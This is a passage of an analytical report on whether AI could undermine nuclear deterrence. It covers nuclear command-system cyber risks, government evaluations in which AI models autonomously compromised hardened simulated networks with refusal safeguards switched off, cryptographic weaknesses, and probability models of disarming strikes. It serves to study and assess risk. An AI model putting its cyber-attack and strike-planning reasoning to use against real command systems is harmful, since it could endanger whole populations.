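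In October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force found no sign of an attack and traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card. The 50 missiles were spread over a large area and made up a ninth of the 450 that the United States then kept in silos. But the other missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected, and officials said that an airborne command post could still have launched the 50. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to cause a much wider failure at a chosen moment and keep repair crews from fixing it.

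### Replacing old equipment

Some American nuclear command equipment is older than the internet. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to nuclear forces. Equipment this old is hard to break into from outside because it has few connections to other networks and runs on parts and code that few people still understand. It is also hard to maintain. Admiral Cecil Haney, who then commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2015 that the ageing systems still worked but the risk of failure was growing.

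Old equipment is not necessarily secure. In 1979, a task group at Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, described the command's warning and communications systems as "fragile". The group was worried about jamming, sabotage and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

Digital replacements contain much more software, and therefore more possible flaws. They also share chips, operating systems and network standards with civilian products. An attacker can buy those products and practise on them, and AI models have been trained on public code and manuals that describe them. Much less has been published about a one-off military circuit from the 1970s. Remote updates let technicians repair a digital system quickly, but give an intruder another possible way in. But modern equipment can also check who sent a message, keep records that reveal tampering, and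 switch to another link when one fails.

Modernisation can also make a command system less varied. Suppose an order can travel by four channels, and an intruder has a one-in-two chance of disabling each. If the channels fail independently, the intruder cuts off all four only about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose all four run the same new software, and there is also a 10 percent chance that a single flaw in it disables them together. In general, if *w* is the probability of such a shared failure, *q* the probability of disabling each channel separately, and *k* the number of channels, the chance of cutting off all of them is

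*w* + (1 − *w*) × *q*ᵏ.

With four channels, this comes to about 16 percent. Doubling to eight channels reduces it to just over 10 percent, but adding more copies can never bring it below 10 percent. A different kind of channel, such as an old radio that shares no software with the others, would help more.

Engineers first designed many back-up systems to withstand bombs. Gartzke and Lindsay recall that in 1962 Paul Baran of RAND proposed keeping surviving stations in contact by routing messages through many imperfect links, an idea that later contributed to the internet. Such a network can keep working when an attacker destroys some of its links, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in software that every station runs.

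### What AI models have shown

No public test of AI hacking has targeted a nuclear command, control, and communications system or a replica of one. The available results come from simulated company networks and from commercial software and hardware.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

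By December the institute had results from a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building it with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

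The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute had switched off the safeguards that make public models refuse such work. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A configuration mistake gave the models better starting access than the designers intended. The network was also small, and some standard protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. However, the test may understate what is possible in other respects, since a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve the results.

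In another evaluation, the security company Irregular found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". Breaking into a well-protected command system would probably be closer in difficulty to an Elite challenge than to breaking into an office network, although the difficulty also depends on how much access the intruder starts with.

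These results are most relevant to the companies that supply NC3. Contractors that make parts, write software or service test equipment have ordinary office networks, where an intruder could steal designs or learn which components a command system uses. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attempts on 1,000 such networks would total about $170,000. An intelligence service whose best hackers could once target only a few suppliers could now try nearly all of them. However, alert defenders would stop many attempts, and each failure could warn other suppliers.

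The results are weaker evidence about NC3 itself, because they do not show that a model could reach a network with no outside connection or understand equipment its developers have never seen. They do show that a model can find its own way through a network that experts have tried to secure, so a shortage of skilled people is becoming less of an obstacle.

This ability is also unlikely to stay limited to a few American companies. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, every nuclear-armed state will be able to use them without a foreign company's permission or knowledge.

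### Weaknesses in cryptography

Nuclear command relies on cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. An enemy who could read the messages might learn that a force was dispersing, and one who could imitate the sender might issue false orders, such as an instruction to stand down.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

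Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, had urged owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods. Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces the advisory. Under American law, national security systems include those that command military forces, so the advisory applies to NC3. The advisory does not reveal whether any part of NC3 uses the weakened cryptography.

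Launch orders may be less exposed than ordinary internet traffic. The newly found weaknesses are probably in older public-key methods, since the post-quantum standards replace those with new public-key methods. Public-key cryptography lets parties who have never met set up a secure connection, but a nuclear force can instead deliver secret keys and sealed codes by hand before they are needed. Public-key methods are more likely to protect the systems around the force, including suppliers' email and the digital signatures that show whether a software update is genuine.

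The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. A launch code is useless once the codes change, but old messages could still reveal procedures or the layout of a network.

Replacing the cryptography will take years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new national security equipment must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and that federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the change. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA warned that some products on sale today may be impossible to secure later. This is a particular problem for nuclear forces, which keep their equipment for decades.

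The new standards may need replacing too. Otto connects the NSA's advisory with separate research by Anthropic that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of them but breaks neither in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have since clarified that the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to that research. But Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run, which is a good reason to design command systems so that engineers can easily change the cryptography.

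### From a supplier's network to a command system

An intruder inside a contractor's network still has to reach the command system and produce a particular effect there. In an essay for the Nautilus Institute, a research group that works on nuclear security, Lindsay (2019) expects digital upgrades to make the security of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) a pressing concern. But he writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

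The most obvious obstacle to hacking nuclear command and control is its isolation from the internet, but attackers can sometimes overcome isolation. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant with no internet connection. Gartzke and Lindsay attribute Stuxnet to the United States and count it as evidence that the country is willing and able to penetrate sensitive foreign nuclear sites. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it targeted Iran's production of nuclear material, not a system for launching weapons.

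Isolation would also remove much of what helped AI models in the Zero Energy test, where they could try something, see the result and adjust. In a closed network, the intruder's software may be unable to report back or receive new instructions. The model would then have to do its work in advance, using stolen documents and whatever equipment the attacker could buy, or run inside the target on computers that are probably too small to run it.

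The US Air Force has many NC3 systems, and a method that works on one may be useless on the next, which adds to an attacker's work. AI should help because a model can analyze many designs at once, but the attacker first has to obtain them.

An intruder also has to keep its access until a war starts, if one ever does. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that an update, inspection or equipment change removes that access. The chance that it lasts a year is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent, and the chance that it lasts three years is about 16 percent. If the plan requires access to five systems at once, and each carries the same independent risk, the chance that the intruder still has access to all five after a year is about 5 percent. An AI system that quickly found new ways in would improve these odds, but each new attempt would give the defender another chance to notice.

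The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target, because switching it off for a minute to test the method would reveal the intrusion. The builders of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, but a copy of a rival's command system would be much harder to build, and the attacker could not be sure that it was accurate.

Even a perfect test score leaves doubt about how reliable a model is. If a model succeeds in all 12 of its runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. Those 12 runs were also against the same network. A government considering a disarming strike would have a single attempt, against a system it had never tried to disable, and could lose several cities if the attempt failed.

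Gartzke and Lindsay suspect that other countries' command systems may be easier to compromise than the American one, especially those of newer nuclear powers such as North Korea. A small force with few command links gives an attacker fewer different systems to compromise, and its engineers may have less experience with skilled intruders.

### Back-ups that do not need the network

Some arrangements for retaliation can work after normal communications have failed. The simplest are the sealed letters aboard British submarines. Because the letters are already on board, no hacker can block or alter them during a war. An enemy also cannot know what they say. A letter may tell the captain not to retaliate, but an attacker would take an enormous risk by assuming so.

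The captain of a British missile submarine has to conclude that an attack has destroyed the government before opening the prime minister's letter of instructions. A long communications failure caused by hackers might look to the crew much like the silence after a nuclear attack. Strict checks reduce the danger of a mistake but lengthen the wait, which matters little because the crew can stay hidden for weeks.

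Russia's Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, uses rockets to send launch orders. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over Russia, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving forces. The three Sirena-M launchers appear to do this job today.

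Perimeter leaves an attacker much less to gain from disrupting Moscow's ordinary communications, because loss of contact is one of the conditions that activate it. It still depends on sensors and radio links that an intruder might compromise, and outsiders do not know how well Russia has protected them. Cut communications and false sensor readings could together imitate a real attack, so the crew in the bunker serves as a human check.

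The United States relies more on aircraft. Airborne command posts can launch silo missiles, and naval aircraft can relay orders to submarines through long trailing antennas. These aircraft help protect against hacking as well as bombing, provided they do not share vulnerable software with the ground stations they replace. An attacker could gain more by cutting the central links in China's more centralised system, though China may have back-ups that it has never made public.

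### A threat that stops working once revealed

A state that overcame all these obstacles would have an advantage it could not advertise. Gartzke and Lindsay build their argument on this problem. Nuclear weapons deter partly because their owners can show them to an enemy. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases without making the missiles any less destructive. A cyber operation usually depends on a flaw or a deception that the target does not know about. If the attacker describes the threat in enough detail to be believed, the target's engineers can find and repair the flaw, but a vague threat is hard to tell from a bluff.

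This makes cyber operations, in their phrase, better suited to "winning than warning". Suppose that, in a crisis, state A has secretly penetrated state B's command system. B believes there is a 95 percent chance that its launch orders would get through, while A believes the chance is only 20 percent. B stands firm because it thinks fear of retaliation will make A back down, and A stands firm because it thinks B can barely retaliate. If A could safely prove its advantage, B might compromise. But proof would let B fix the vulnerability, so A says nothing and both continue towards war. A's estimate may also be wrong, and even if it is right, A faces a one-in-five chance of catastrophic nuclear retaliation.

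A Cold War episode illustrates the same pressure. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on an alleged American programme called CANOPY WING, which included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false commands in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay admit that the details are sketchy. They doubt that anyone would seriously have planned to disable Soviet command without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would soon have restored its communications and expected an attack. The United States could have used the method only once, so it would have had reason to use it as part of a massive strike or not at all.

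Gartzke and Lindsay think that an intrusion into nuclear command and control is more dangerous when the victim does not discover it. A government that finds holes in its command system learns that it is weaker than it thought and may compromise, whereas one that does not know may keep making threats it can no longer carry out. Many analysts worry most about intrusions that are discovered, because the victim's leaders might fire before they lose the ability to do so.

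The argument has some weak points. Nuclear forces are less open than it suggests, because mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. A state can reveal how many it has without revealing where they are, but its rival still has to guess how many would survive. Governments also know that others are trying to hack them, so B is unlikely to feel entirely sure of its command system. Gartzke and Lindsay also allow that a reputation for skilled hacking may make rivals generally more cautious, and that some hidden hardware might be too hard to remove during a short crisis, in which case the attacker could safely reveal it.

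AI could widen that exception. If a model can find a new way into a system within days, an attacker loses less by disclosing the old one as a warning. This is plausible for commercial software but much less so for an isolated command network, where an attacker may have spent years gaining a single point of access. There, the attacker would still need secrecy, and faster repair by the defender would give it more reason to act before losing access.

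There is little evidence about how real leaders would behave in such a crisis. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study that used wargames, notes broad agreement among researchers that cyber operations create dangerous incentives to use nuclear weapons. But it found that their work does not show which routes to nuclear use are most likely or how decision-makers would see the threat.

### Using AI to find and repair one's own flaws

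The AI models that help intruders also help defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter urging quick action on cyber defence. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that AI is already giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years". The signatories also expected attacks to become more numerous and more complicated in the following months, and described the present as a "defenders' window". Some signatories sell these models and so have a commercial interest in the claim that AI helps defenders.

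The discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography is a stronger example. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models before release, told the government what they had found, and gave the owners of vulnerable systems time to change them. An adversary who found the same weaknesses first would have had strong reason to keep them secret.

The owner of a command system has advantages over an intruder. Its engineers have the complete designs and source code, and they can build an exact replica and have an AI model attack it as often as they like. They can also stop an intrusion that depends on several flaws by repairing any one of them, at least until the intruder finds a substitute. Suppose an intrusion depends on four flaws, and the defenders find and repair half of all the flaws in the system. If each of the four independently has an even chance of being repaired, the probability that all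 four remain is one in 16, or about 6 percent.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them, however. An office can install an update overnight and reverse it if something stops working, but a nuclear force has to make sure that the change will not block a real order or allow an unauthorised launch, and it may have to take equipment out of service to install it. If a model reported thousands of possible flaws, engineers could need years to work through them, and anyone who stole the list would learn where the system might be vulnerable. For old hardware that nobody can update, the only remedies may be to replace it or isolate it further.

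An AI tool that inspects secret command software also needs protection, because it has to run inside the protected network and its maker becomes another supplier that an enemy might try to compromise. Engineers can limit this risk by running the tool on a separate replica of the system and having people check each change before it reaches the working one.

Searching for flaws in order to fix them can also protect a rival. Commercial chips and operating systems are used worldwide, so when a manufacturer repairs a flaw found with an American AI model, Russian and Chinese users can usually install the same update. But an intelligence service that finds the flaw first can keep it secret and use it to break into a rival's command network. If the rival detects the intrusion, it may not be able to tell whether the intruders are collecting information or preparing an attack.

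## Whether the pieces add up to a disarming strike

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to combine the methods described so far, finding the launchers, following the submarines and disrupting the command system at almost the same moment. Even success rates that would be excellent in a conventional war could leave the victim with enough weapons to destroy several cities.

### Why partial success is not enough

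Suppose a state has 50 launchers and submarines that could retaliate, and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the expected number of survivors is 50 × (1 − *p*), and the chance of destroying all 50 is *p*⁵⁰. The table also covers 200 targets, about the number of mobile launchers Russia has.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average survivors of 50 | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average survivors of 200 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
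|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 20 | practically zero |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even 95 percent would be hard to reach, because the attacker has to locate each target, recognise it, strike before it moves and use a weapon that works. If each of these four steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the attacker destroys a given target only 81 percent of the time. On average, about nine of the 50 targets survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about one in 29,000.

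Real outcomes are rarely independent, because one cause can affect many targets. Suppose the attacker normally has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a decoy design the attacker's software has never seen, and that design would cut the attacker's chance against each target to 50 percent. The chance of destroying all 50 targets falls only from 61 to 54 percent, but a failure could now leave about 25 survivors instead of one or two. A cyberattack that relies on a single software flaw has the same weakness, because the defender can stop the whole attack by fixing that flaw.

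Shared causes can also help the attacker. In the decoy example, the attacker destroys 94 percent of the targets on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 50 would be only 5 percent. The actual chance is 54 percent because most of the failures happen together, in the one case in ten where the decoys work. A stolen list of hiding places, or a flaw in a radio that every launcher carries, could likewise make complete success much more likely than the average suggests.

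The attacker would struggle to find out beforehand which of these cases it faced. Fetter and Sankaran point out that rivals may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so software that had tracked every launcher for years could still fail when war began.

### What the models find for China

An exchange model calculates how much of a nuclear force would survive an attack and what the surviving weapons could do in return. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, used a simplified exchange model to test whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Because China still kept its force small for decades, he concludes that its standard for effective deterrence is very low.

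China's nuclear force was vulnerable in theory well before modern machine learning, and nobody attacked it. This is only weak evidence that the force deterred anyone, because its two rivals may not have had a strong enough reason to attack at the time.

The CSIS simulation applies Wu's model to the Chinese force of 2025 and a possible force of 2035. Its main assumptions are:

- In a crisis, China moves its mobile intercontinental missiles from their garrisons to underground sites.
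- The United States detects the launchers with probabilities derived from Wu's study.
- By 2035, every mobile missile brigade now deployed or in development has all its launchers.
- Half of the silo missiles in 2035 carry nuclear warheads in peacetime.

Almost no silo missiles survive in either year, and very few mobile launchers survive an attack while the force is at peacetime readiness. More of the force survives if it is on high alert. The earlier figures for the 2030s, at most 22 surviving launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, assume that the force is on high alert, that American surveillance keeps improving, and that Chinese planners are cautious about how many of their warheads would work.

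Surveillance would have to improve much further to leave no survivors. If 22 is the expected number, halving each launcher's chance of escape would still leave an average of 11. An attacker that wanted a 90 percent chance of leaving none would have to cut each launcher's chance of escape by a factor of about 200.

CSIS also thinks China's missile submarines are unlikely to provide a survivable force, partly because American forces would probably confine them to bastions from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. But the submarines would still be armed, and an attacker would have to consider the American territory, overseas bases and allies within range of their missiles.

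The attacker could also run short of warheads. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold back half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia, which leaves about 835 warheads. Aiming two at each of China's 343 silos would use 686 and leave about 150 for everything else. By the barrage formula, those 150 would cover only 10 to 37 of China's 132 mobile launchers, depending on their speed, if the launchers had been moving for 15 minutes. The United States could load more warheads from storage or use conventional cruise missiles, but CSIS warns that a war might already have used up the cruise missiles and that they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China.

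The findings do not apply to every nuclear power. CSIS attributes China's problem mainly to China's own choices about what to build, such as investing heavily in silos that an attacker can easily locate. Russia has more mobile launchers and quieter submarines than China, and American submarines patrol much larger areas.

### How much survival deters

*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) defines first-strike uncertainty as the probability that a state launching a first strike will suffer nuclear retaliation. There is no agreed threshold for it. In the 50-target example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of success against each target would face a first-strike uncertainty of 39 percent. Wu reserves the term "assured retaliation" for a force that could strike back even after a surprise attack, when it had no warning and was at its ordinary level of alert.

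Wu adapts the Cold War question "how much is enough?" to ask how much uncertainty about a first strike's success is enough to deter it. He thinks Lieber and Press went too far when they argued in an earlier article that the United States could disarm China, because they assumed perfect American intelligence. But he also criticises the political scientist Avery Goldstein for being too confident that uncertainty deters, since the chance of retaliation might be too small to matter.

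Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, although reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. He was talking about whether the United States would be willing to retaliate on behalf of its allies. His remark is a politician's rule of thumb and does not establish how many weapons have to survive.

Wu looks for a historical threshold by asking when leaders began to believe that China could retaliate. He argues that rivals believed it once China could deliver its weapons and had made them somewhat survivable through mobility and concealment. Proof that the missiles were ready to fire was hard to get, so rivals probably assumed they were. Chinese leaders knew more about their own force, and also wanted their troops to be able to launch the missiles independently. Even so, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw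 the weapons programme, described its purpose as a "rudimentary means of counter strike". Wu takes this to mean that Nie wanted retaliation to be possible rather than certain.

This kind of deterrence depends on each side knowing its own weaknesses and overestimating its rival's strength. AI could undermine it by making an attacker more confident, even wrongly. If software lists the positions of 50 launchers with 99 percent confidence, a leader might stop doubting that a strike would work, even if the software has missed launchers its designers never thought to look for. A state that relies on quiet submarines is less vulnerable to this, because its deterrent depends less on how much the attacker trusts its own sensors.

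The threshold also depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe a long-running dispute over strikes that destroy most but not all of an arsenal. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining tenth could devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think that a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States can limit damage. Winter-Levy thinks technology cannot settle how much damage is unacceptable, because that is a political question.

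A crisis could change the answer. Suppose a leader believes that striking first carries a 40 percent chance of losing two cities, while being struck first would mean losing 20. Striking first then means losing 0.8 cities on average, so a leader who counts only the country's own cities would see it as the better choice once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 4 percent. Few leaders would decide this way, and the calculation leaves out everyone killed in the other country. But it shows how a surviving force that easily deters an attack in peacetime might fail to do so when leaders think war is coming anyway.

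### Whether a large lead in AI could change the costs

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that a successful attacker would have to do:

1. prevent launch on warning;
2. find and destroy the submarines;
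3. find and destroy the mobile launchers;
4. destroy the silos;
5. intercept any missiles that survive;
6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

He believes that all six are physically possible but that doing them on the necessary scale has always been too expensive.

His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays to add a weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading state could neutralise new missiles more cheaply than its rival could build them.

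Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. His example reverses the ratio between the two prices, which would take a hundredfold cut.

His evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Production and launches make up the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and office work for free but production and launches cost the same as before, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three.

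Larger savings would have to come from production, and Pimpale gives a reason to expect some. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is the cost of design and testing, which manufacturers spread over few units. Mass production has already made satellites far cheaper, so a tenfold fall in the price of some military equipment is plausible.

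It is less plausible that only one side's costs would fall. A rival a year behind in AI would get many of the same savings a year later. The defender can also choose to build decoys, and if a decoy costs $10,000, even a $100,000 interceptor is too expensive to use against it. Pimpale's argument is therefore strongest when the defender has little AI of its own and responds mainly by building more missiles and silos.

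**A surprise attack in peacetime.** In a longer technical essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks the most feasible way for a leading state to use such an advantage is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could hit everything else in under ten minutes, while he estimates that the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch.

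This plan avoids most of the difficulty of hunting launchers on the road, and it fits the CSIS finding that few Chinese mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime. The submarines at sea are a much bigger obstacle. Pimpale proposes to find them with satellite radar and lasers and follow them with underwater drones, but earlier sections described serious physical limits on all three. Fetter and Sankaran add that a submarine 100 metres down and moving at five knots (about nine kilometres an hour) makes no detectable surface waves.

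Preparing for the strike could also reveal the plan. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build the necessary forces. A rival that noticed could keep more launchers in the field and more submarines at sea, so the attack would not catch them at their bases. He suggests disguising some of the weapons, for example as data centres in orbit, but acknowledges that a single spy could expose the scheme. He also accepts that even an extremely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments on real hardware.

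**Intercepting the survivors.** Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan viable because it would let the first strike miss a few weapons. He assumes the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Against 30 warheads, roughly the number that survive in the CSIS simulation, about ten would get through even if China used no decoys. Firing seven interceptors at each warhead, or 210 in all, would give an 89 percent chance of stopping every one, but only if the interceptors failed independently, and one good decoy design could fool them all. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would add interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) lists its aims as stopping rogue attacks and attacks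 on the national leadership. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate that covering China's silo fields would take at least several thousand orbiting interceptors under the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones. About a fifth would need replacing each year. Pimpale imagines about 100,000, made cheaper by AI, whereas Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) rejects the programme on both grounds. AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can hide its best decoys until a war, attack the satellites, or deliver weapons by other means, such as the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

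In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) focus on the speed of research rather than its cost. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as would have taken a century at the old pace. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines, but sensing would already have reached the level once expected 50 years after that submarine's retirement.

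The paper offers this example to illustrate how uncertain the future is, not as a prediction. Ten times as much research also wouldn't necessarily mean ten times the detection range, because the physical limits on sonar would remain. The same AI could help engineers design quieter machinery and better decoys. But the example points to a real problem for navies. Submarines take many years to design and build and then serve for decades, so a navy could not quickly replace them if someone found a new way to detect them.

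### Why some retaliation would probably survive

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI will help with every part of a first strike but doubt that it would give an attacker enough confidence to launch one. They point to the physical limits on detection, and emphasise that countermeasures such as netting, decoys and faster driving do not require equally advanced AI and that the attacker has to overcome all of them at once.

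They also stress that nobody could rehearse a simultaneous attack on every submarine, launcher and command post. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that no countermeasure had worked against the system, then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

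History gives some support to the idea that leaders hold back. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethics, public opinion and fear of starting another war. Pimpale's longer essay describes a secret 1983 American study that found the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At a 99 percent success rate against each silo, about 14 would have survived.

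These examples do not show that leaders will always hold back. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral objection. A leader might also come to trust an AI system that had been right about everything else for years. That record would be poor evidence about a disarming strike, which would be unlike anything the system had done before, but it could still persuade a leader in a crisis.

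Fetter and Sankaran reach a similar conclusion to Lalwani and Winter-Levy in a different way. They examined how small satellites, hypersonic weapons, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technology could affect deterrence over the next 10 to 20 years, and found that all five could have mixed effects. For example, small satellites help an attacker search for launchers, but they also make the defender's communications harder to destroy. If 30,000 Starlink satellites were in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon anywhere on Earth.

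They therefore think a state competing with other technologically advanced powers is unlikely to gain a lasting advantage in damage limitation. A country that fell behind in one technology would look for an advantage in another. Their conclusion does not rule out a temporary advantage, and it may not apply to a country that has fallen behind in most technologies at once.

The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Pimpale's and theirs. It argues that even with a large technological lead, a first strike alone would be too uncertain to justify the risk, but one combined with missile defences might succeed. On this view, deterrence mainly gives a country time to develop its own AI. China could probably use the time well because it has a strong AI industry. Russia has a large arsenal but little AI, and smaller nuclear powers have less of both. The post offers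 judgements rather than a model, but its distinction between rivals is useful because a lead over Russia or North Korea could be much larger than a lead over China.

### If progress is faster than adaptation

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how quickly a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage and how quickly its rival can adapt. Suppose the leading state needs 12 months to build a new tracking system into its forces and learn to trust it, while the rival needs 30 months to change how it hides its launchers. If both start at the same time, the rival is vulnerable for 18 months. If the rival could adapt within a year by changing its drills, it would avoid this period of vulnerability.

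Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge that very fast progress, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their assessment. They still expect armed forces to adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories invent it. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig likewise told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. An attacker's slow adoption protects its rival only if the rival's own institutions adapt at least as fast.

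How soon the rival reacts also depends on what it can see. Thousands of new interceptors in orbit would be obvious, and sensors spread across an ocean would be hard to conceal. But a state that used better software on images and signals it already collects could become much better at finding launchers without any visible change. In the example above, a rival that noticed the new system a year late would be vulnerable for 30 months instead of 18.

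## How conventional and defensive activity reaches nuclear forces

A government with no plan for a disarming strike can still endanger its rival's nuclear forces. While protecting its ships, watching for signs of an attack or fighting a conventional war, it may find, hit or hack systems that the rival needs for nuclear retaliation. Strategists call this danger inadvertent escalation, in which military actions or threats make a conflict more violent without anyone intending it.

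The idea owes much to Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), a book about the forces that faced each other in Europe in the 1980s. Posen, an American political scientist, argued that ordinary land, sea and air warfare could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if there was no accident and no leader wanted a nuclear war. Posen's earlier article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), dealt with NATO's northern flank. The Soviet navy kept many missile submarines in the Barents Sea, near the bases of its conventional fleet. Western submarines that went there to sink Soviet attack submarines would therefore also have threatened part of the Soviet second-strike force.

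### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018), who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, extended the argument to satellites, radars and transmitters, many of them in orbit or far from any likely battlefield. He points out that much of this equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. Russian radars that watch for incoming warheads also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. China's air-defence radars protect both its nuclear and conventional forces.

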